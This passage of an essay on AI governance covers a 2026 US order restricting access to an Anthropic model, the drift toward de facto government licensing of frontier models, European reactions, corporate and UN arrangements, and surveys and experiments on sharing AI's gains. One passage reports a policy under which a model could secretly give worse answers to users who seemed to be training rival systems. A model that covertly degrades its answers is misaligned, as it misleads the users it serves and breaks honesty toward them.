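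The lack of published reasons matters more because the government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. The Defense Department had declared the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California ruled that the declaration was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism during contract negotiations, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The ruling does not show that the June order had the same motive. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* is right that outsiders could not tell whether officials were acting on a safety concern or punishing a company they disliked.

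Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a law with a fair and transparent process. A company has an interest in a process it can influence, but users would benefit too, especially if they could take part.

### How a voluntary scheme became hard to refuse

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order explicitly rules out a licensing requirement.

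OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June. It said it had planned a broader launch but limited it at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the "long-term default". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20. The government cleared a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July.

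Nobody had ordered OpenAI to do this. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". OpenAI may also have had other reasons, since it was already working with officials on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

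Kessler's testimony supports Conner. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler said companies now know the government has "tools" to limit a model's spread. The Center for American Progress is on the left, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the result as involuntary licensing.

Until the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI chose who could try their most powerful models early. By mid-July the government was making that choice, according to CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), though a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. The administration reportedly finished its frontier AI framework in early August and declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's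 New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026) says it is still unclear which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with other governments. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) raised similar complaints two months earlier.

Conner warns that officials could, for example, secretly decide that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee is not, and give the Republicans better AI before an election. There is no evidence that they have done this. If they did, the Democrats might never find out, and the public could not hold anyone responsible for a decision it did not know about.

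Conner accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to write the rules, with compulsory disclosure, a right to go to court and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. These would be large improvements for Americans. Foreign users would benefit from the disclosure, but they have no representatives in Congress, and Conner does not propose giving them a say in the decision.

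### The reaction in Europe

European governments got no exemption for being allies. The Next Web (2026) lists NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among the institutions that lost access to Anthropic's restricted models. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. According to The Decoder, a European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and called the episode a further reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty. The spokesperson also acknowledged that such models raise serious cybersecurity concerns, according to Euronews (2026).

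Businesses worried more about what else they could lose than about Fable 5, which had been available for only three days. European companies use American AI in their daily work, and Fortune (2026) reports that they realised a foreign government could cut it off "with no warning and no appeal". The European Union gets more than 80% of its digital products and infrastructure from abroad. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note published three days after the order, treats the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

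Politicians who agree on little else drew the same conclusion. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, mentions Gabriel Attal, a centrist candidate for the French presidency, and Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, who lead nationalist parties in France and the Netherlands. French leaders wanted their government to give more support to Mistral, a Paris company that develops its own models. Riso (2026), in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed*, asks instead for Europe to have a say in the rules, so that companies and governments elsewhere do not make them alone.

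A strong European developer would help Europeans, since they could vote against a government that cut them off or take it to a European court. It would help countries outside Europe less. A clinic in Kenya that used a French model would depend on the French government instead of the American one, although two possible suppliers would still be safer than one.

Poorer countries have had even less influence over the supply of chips. In January 2025 President Biden's administration issued a rule that capped how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, with exceptions for close allies. President Trump's administration withdrew it that May, before it took effect. The withdrawal helped countries that wanted to build data centres, but they had no vote on either decision.

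### Whether safety justifies restricting access

The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, thinks people have become too willing to accept such restrictions. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he criticises companies and does not discuss the June order. He agrees that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but objects that a handful of companies now decide, in the name of safety, who can do research on the best models and which research they may do.

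Konwinski's example is a policy under which Anthropic's model could give worse answers, without notice, to people who seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers protested and the company reversed the policy. Konwinski thinks Anthropic was wrong both to adopt the policy and to assume that the decision was its to make, a view close to Joshua Greene's "It's not yours".

Konwinski argues that restriction can also make AI less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because many people could look for mistakes and challenge accepted ideas. The universities that made many of the early breakthroughs in AI can hardly get access to the systems built on them. He also points to the internet, where engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee kept the basic technology open for anyone to build on without asking permission.

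In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) makes the usual reply that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Aviation is therefore a less helpful precedent than Konwinski suggests, because regulators can ground every aircraft of a dangerous type within hours. The internet comparison also has a weakness, because the rules for sending a web page did not by themselves give anyone the knowledge to break into a bank.

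Konwinski accepts some limits on openness, however. He proposes a research commons, an institution funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, with enough computing power and talent for independent scientists to work at the frontier. It could study a dangerous model without publishing it. This would answer much of the objection, but the commons would have to decide who gets access, as Anthropic does now. Its decisions might be fairer if it published its criteria and let people appeal. Funding would also be a problem, since Konwinski himself says a new frontier model costs billions of dollars to train.

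The June order also shows that a commons would not be independent of governments. If its computers were in the United States, a letter from the Commerce Department might cut off its foreign researchers overnight. Publishing its models would protect those researchers' access better, partly because American export rules exempt software that is already widely available. Konwinski's argument is therefore most convincing for models that could not help anyone cause a catastrophe. Restricting access to more dangerous models is reasonable, but neither a company nor a president should be able to choose the users in private.

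### The rules companies set for themselves

Companies often restrict access without a government order. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners itself, and OpenAI had a similar group, called Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. OpenAI also paused work on an experimental model after the model displayed advanced hacking abilities, as Riso describes. Outsiders who disagree with such a decision can complain or buy from a competitor, but they usually have no right to a hearing.

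Other restrictions depend on where people live or who owns their employer. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are majority-owned from countries it does not support, such as China, even if they operate elsewhere. In April 2025 Meta published the parameters of its Llama 4 models under a licence that did not give people and companies based in the European Union the right to use them directly. Meta had complained about European regulation, and the exclusion put pressure on regulators but harmed programmers who had no part in the dispute.

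Chinese companies have done the most to make capable models available without such conditions. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell it. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, have also published many models. A ministry that runs one of these on its own computers does not need permission from the American or Chinese government to keep using it. The companies have commercial reasons for publishing, such as winning users abroad who might otherwise choose an American service.

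Companies that release open models can stop doing so. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model in 2025, closed and sold access to it online. The Chinese government could tell companies to keep future models closed too.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American framework does not cover open models, partly because it relies on developers' voluntary cooperation and Chinese laboratories are unlikely to cooperate. This limits what the framework can achieve. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, Kimi K2.7 could write the same attack code that led the government to act against Fable 5, and the government could not have withdrawn Kimi with a letter to Moonshot. The case for restricting an American model is much weaker when a published model can do the same thing.

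### Who the companies answer to

Ownership determines who can change these rules. When OpenAI took outside investment in 2019, it told investors that its mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity came before any obligation to make a profit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

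The company still has a duty to humanity, but in most decisions that duty no longer has automatic priority. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, secured an exception for questions of safety and security, on which the directors must consider only the mission. The non-profit foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. The foundation also received about 26% of the company and promised to spend $25 billion, or roughly $3 for each person in the world, initially on health and on making society more resilient to AI.

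Humanity as a whole cannot enforce any of this. Voters in Delaware and California elect the two attorneys general, but people elsewhere, such as a farmer in Malawi, have no equivalent say. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance its purposes properly. In a listed company, they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

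Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has tried to limit its shareholders' power. In 2023 it announced that a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, would gain the power to elect a majority of its directors. This may protect the company's mission from investors who want quick profits, but the trustees choose their own successors, so the public does not control them. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth. If they do, the material benefits could be very large, though the founders would decide who received them.

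### What international bodies have done

The United Nations gives poorer countries the most seats. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel whose measurements of access are cited above. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Every member state can take part in it, and one of its two chairs must come from a developing country. No more than two of the panel's 40 members may come from any one country.

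Neither the UN's AI panel nor its AI dialogue has much power. The panel can only report, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. The dialogue lets governments discuss AI, after which the chairs publish a summary. Neither can order a company to release a model or a government to restore access to one. Even so, the United States opposed the panel. It and Paraguay cast the only votes against the panel's members when the General Assembly approved them in February 2026, with 117 countries in favour. The United States had one vote, like every other country, but it has about three-quarters of the known computing power for AI.

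There is also little money for widening access to AI. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global fund of $3 billion to help developing countries with skills, data and computing power. That would be about 45 cents for each person in those countries, and the five big American technology companies were on course to spend as much on infrastructure every day and a half. The $3 billion was only a target. Donors had made firmer promises to Current AI, a foundation that France helped launch in February 2025 to pay for AI in the public interest. It started with $400 million from governments, philanthropists and companies, and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

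China offered an alternative in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. This appeals to governments that cannot buy American chips, and China's published models make it more credible. But China left the organisation's rules to be negotiated later with countries that wanted to join. A poorer country would need to know how votes would be divided, how much computing power China would contribute, and whether China could withdraw it. Without good answers, the country might end up depending on Beijing instead of Washington.

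France sought agreement on common aims for AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI and wider access to it. The United States and Britain did not sign. The statement was not binding, so the countries that signed it did not have to share anything.

Guterres has repeatedly urged governments to cooperate on AI, but the United States voted against creating even a panel of scientists. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade the United States to cooperate.

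## Surveys and experiments on how people want the gains shared

Most of the people affected by the decisions of 2025 and 2026 had no vote on them. Pollsters have asked some of these people what they expect from AI and how they would share the gains, and a few researchers have run experiments in which people chose rules for sharing small sums of real money.

### Who people expect to gain

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. In the survey, 51% thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7% thought AI would narrow it. The rest mostly expected little difference or were unsure. Pew asked only about the gap, so someone who expects AI to make Malawi richer, but America richer still, would give the same answer as someone who expects AI to make Malawi poorer.

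Pew also surveyed 37 countries and found pessimism about AI's effect on both jobs and economic inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Americans were the third most pessimistic about jobs, with 71% expecting AI to reduce them (TechSpot, 2026, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*). This expectation is more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*).

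Five days later Gallup published results that seem to show the opposite. In 34 of the 37 countries it polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative, as Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. But someone can enjoy using a free AI tutor and still expect her employer to replace her with AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found nearly equal excitement and nervousness, often in the same people.

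People in poorer countries tend to be more hopeful about AI. In a poll that GZERO Media (2026) describes, Nigerians were the most positive about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil, while Americans and Canadians were the most negative. This is surprising, because countries that depend on low-wage work may have the most to lose. One explanation is that people compare AI with what they already have, so an AI doctor may appeal more to a Nigerian who has no doctor than to a Canadian who has a good one.

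Another explanation is that the surveys reach different kinds of people. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports more trust in AI and more benefits from it in emerging economies, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that the Nigerians in that online study were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. Pew avoids this problem by interviewing people face to face in Nigeria, Kenya and India. But in 2025, only 12% of the Kenyans and 14% of the Indians it interviewed had heard or read a lot about AI, which means many respondents were judging a technology they knew little about.

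Stanford HAI cites a survey in which 69% of American AI experts expected AI to be good for the economy, compared with 21% of the public. The experts understand the technology better, but that does not make them impartial, because they are also more likely to work in an industry that will profit from it.

### Whom people trust to control it

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports a 2025 survey of 25 countries. In the median country, 53% of adults trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Of the three, the EU has the least control over the leading models. Most people trusted their own country to regulate AI, though the share ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. Indonesians and South Africans were more likely to trust China than the United States.

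Reported trust in AI companies depends heavily on who runs the survey and how they ask. Google reports that in a 21-country poll Ipsos (2026) ran for it, 74% of people were confident in technology companies to oversee AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, based on more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, found that about 34% trust AI companies. It also found that 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, although companies decide how those chatbots behave.

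Google's poll also asked people whether they would rather foster AI innovation in science and medicine or protect industries through regulation, and 58% chose innovation. The wording makes regulation sound like a favour to established businesses. In a Verasight poll of Americans, 81% said the government should be able to block an AI system found to pose a risk.

### What people would do with the money

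The Collective Intelligence Project and the Windfall Trust ran the most detailed survey about sharing AI wealth, questioning 1,041 people in 64 countries. That averages about 16 people per country, too few to learn much about any one country. They recruited participants online, so the results provide little evidence about people without internet access, and 67% of participants were under 35.

When asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46% of respondents chose the fact that AI is built on shared human knowledge. Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13% as payment for personal data. Compensation for lost jobs was narrowly the top reason in Europe, and it was also the top reason in the Middle East and North Africa. The most popular reason overall resembles Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument based on the common stock of knowledge, and it seems to support paying everyone.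 But if money were short, 55% would give more to fewer people in real need, and 64% would start with the poorest regions even if AI had not caused their poverty.

Participants also gave conflicting answers about cash. If AI automated many local jobs, 57% would want free public services for their community and 10% would want cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its help, 67% wanted cash sent directly to people and 9% wanted government grants or better services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust governments to provide them, which is consistent with the 56% who distrusted their own government. A fund could claim public support for either policy by quoting only one of the answers.

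When asked to choose between a society with guaranteed jobs and one with a guaranteed income, 52% of participants chose jobs and 39% chose income. However, the guaranteed jobs came with shorter hours and better conditions, and only 27% of participants thought their current job was good. People in richer regions tended to want less work, while those in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa wanted higher earnings. About 80% of participants from sub-Saharan Africa thought the benefits of AI were likely to reach their region.

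When asked who should control a new fund, 52% wanted a small team of experts, but 69% wanted a large representative council once the fund operated worldwide. More people wanted to choose the council's members for their expertise (48%) than to elect them (34%). A council chosen for expertise might be competent but could be hard to remove. It would control only the money, since the survey asked about running a fund, not AI.

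Americans seem open to public ownership of AI companies. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026) measured support for Senator Sanders's plan to put half of the companies' stock in a national fund. Among 1,690 adults, 69% supported the plan when the question didn't name Sanders and 64% when it did. Republican support fell from 59% to 48% when he was named.

*What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), by the American policy group CSAIP, tested support for 79 economic policies. Respondents saw a short argument for and against each policy, then had to choose a side. Supporters outnumbered opponents for 61 of the policies. Job training and similar help for workers got more support than taxes, income support or public ownership. Making people choose can make a vague feeling look like an opinion, but the support is more convincing than in most polls because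 respondents had seen an argument against each policy.

Few surveys ask people to share with foreigners at their own expense. Adrien Fabre and his colleagues asked this about climate policy in a study of more than 40,000 people in 20 countries. They found majority support for a worldwide carbon price that would fund an equal basic income for everyone on Earth, although the average person in a rich country would lose money. An AI dividend might be similarly popular, but survey respondents don't have to pay for the schemes they support.

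### Choosing without knowing your place

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles without knowing their own position, into five studies with 2,508 participants. In one version, each participant harvested trees in an online game with three computer players. Some players had fields full of trees and others had sparse fields. An AI assistant could help the best-placed players, which would produce the largest total harvest, or the worst-placed.

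Some participants chose the assistant's rule before they knew which field they would get, and others chose after they knew. Those who did not know were more likely to choose a rule that helped the worst-placed, and more often gave fairness as their reason. Their politics and attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them.

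Weidinger's participants chose between only two rules, and might have preferred a guaranteed minimum if she had offered one. In experiments that began in the 1980s, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked small groups of students to agree on a rule for distributing income before they knew their own. Most groups chose the highest average income that guaranteed everyone a minimum, and almost none chose Rawls's difference principle. In the earlier comparison of four outcomes, the students' rule with a minimum of 50 would select (220, 60), while Rawls's would select (70, 70).

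Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman found in 2019 that people who had first reasoned behind a veil of ignorance were more willing to do whatever helped the most people, for example by giving to a more effective charity. So the veil doesn't always lead people to favour the worst-off, and their choices behind it seem to depend on which options researchers offer them.

### An AI that designs a popular rule

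Raphael Koster and his colleagues, also at DeepMind, used an AI to design the options. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), four players received unequal amounts of money and decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them. If one player starts with 10 coins and gives 5, while the other three start with 4 each and give everything, the fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

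| Rule for dividing the fund | Richer player ends with | Each poorer player ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins given | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins given | 8.9 | 7.8 |

Koster's team trained computer players to imitate how people had contributed and voted, and the AI tested rules on them until it found one likely to win votes. New groups of people then played under both the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted for one of them. The AI's rule won the vote against each of the three rules in the table. It resembled the third rule but was harsher on free riders, returning almost nothing to people who gave less than about half of their money.

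This is an impressive result, but the AI's goal was to win votes, and in many of these games three poorer players could outvote one richer player. The same method could produce a rule that unfairly took money from an unpopular minority. Everyone affected by the rule could also vote on it, whereas foreigners affected by a national scheme would have no vote.

Both DeepMind studies are early work, although Weidinger's five studies partly replicate one another and Koster's team later used a similar method to help players manage a shared resource without exhausting it. Neither team set out to compare rich and poor countries. The best evidence comparing them comes from a study that didn't involve AI, in which Ingvild Almås and her colleagues asked more than 65,000 people in 60 countries whether to redistribute money between two workers. People generally accepted more inequality when one worker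 had been more productive than when one had been lucky, but views of fairness differed considerably between countries. How people would share AI profits may therefore depend on whether they think the owners earned them.

### A "will of humanity"

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) go much further than polling and propose that the most powerful institutions and AI systems should follow the "will of humanity". They define this roughly as the considered preferences about possible futures that people would act on. Large numbers of people would discuss these futures, AI would help run the discussions, and the results would be open to everyone. Konya and colleagues argue that humanity should choose its own future, and that a powerful system with any other aim might take that choice away.

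They represent the will of humanity as a grid with a row for each person. In this small invented version, three people score three futures from −10 to 10.

| | Future A | Future B | Future C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Boris | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Carmen | −8 | 6 | 3 |

A majority prefers A, B has the highest total, and the worst-off person does best under C. Konya and colleagues accept that they need a rule for turning the grid into a decision, but they don't say which rule is right. So even knowing exactly what everyone wanted would not settle the dispute about equality.

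Majorities can also contradict one another. Suppose one third of people rank clinics above cash and cash above jobs, another third rank cash above jobs and jobs above clinics, and the last third rank jobs above clinics and clinics above cash. Then two thirds prefer clinics to cash, two thirds prefer cash to jobs, and two thirds prefer jobs to clinics. If people vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide which option wins.

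Another difficulty is that people may stop wanting what they cannot have. The philosopher Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive, and compared them to those of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A woman who has never been able to see a doctor might be delighted with a chatbot and never think of asking for a clinic. Discussion could make her aware of better options, but the organisers would have to decide which ones to mention.

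The organisers may also lack the power to act on the results. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery to reflect the world's population, presented a declaration to the UN climate summit in Glasgow, which had no obligation to follow it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic, which decided how much to adopt, trained an experimental model on the results and later added one principle, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. The Collective Intelligence Project says in *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, that "usable leverage remains limited".

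In Ireland, a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen people recommended in 2017 that the country relax its ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. People in different countries who use the same AI model have no comparable vote.

### What preferences can settle

People's preferences are good evidence about what form help should take, but much weaker evidence about who has a claim to it. If most people in a district want a clinic instead of a monthly payment, a fund should usually listen, because residents know their own needs better than its managers do. The 69% support among Americans for public ownership of AI stock shows that the idea could win votes, but a farmer in Malawi who wasn't surveyed might still be owed a share. Even if she and all her neighbours wanted a share, that would not prove that they were owed one.

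Choices made behind a veil of ignorance deserve more weight because people cannot tailor the rules to benefit themselves. But the veil in Weidinger's game hid only which field a player would get. Researchers could also ask people to choose a rule for sharing AI profits as if they did not know whether they would be born in California or Malawi, though a company or government could still ignore their choice.

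People's right to a say also does not depend on whether they would choose correctly. A nurse whose clinic relies on an AI model has good reason to want a vote on whether to withdraw it, even if experts would have made the same decision without her.
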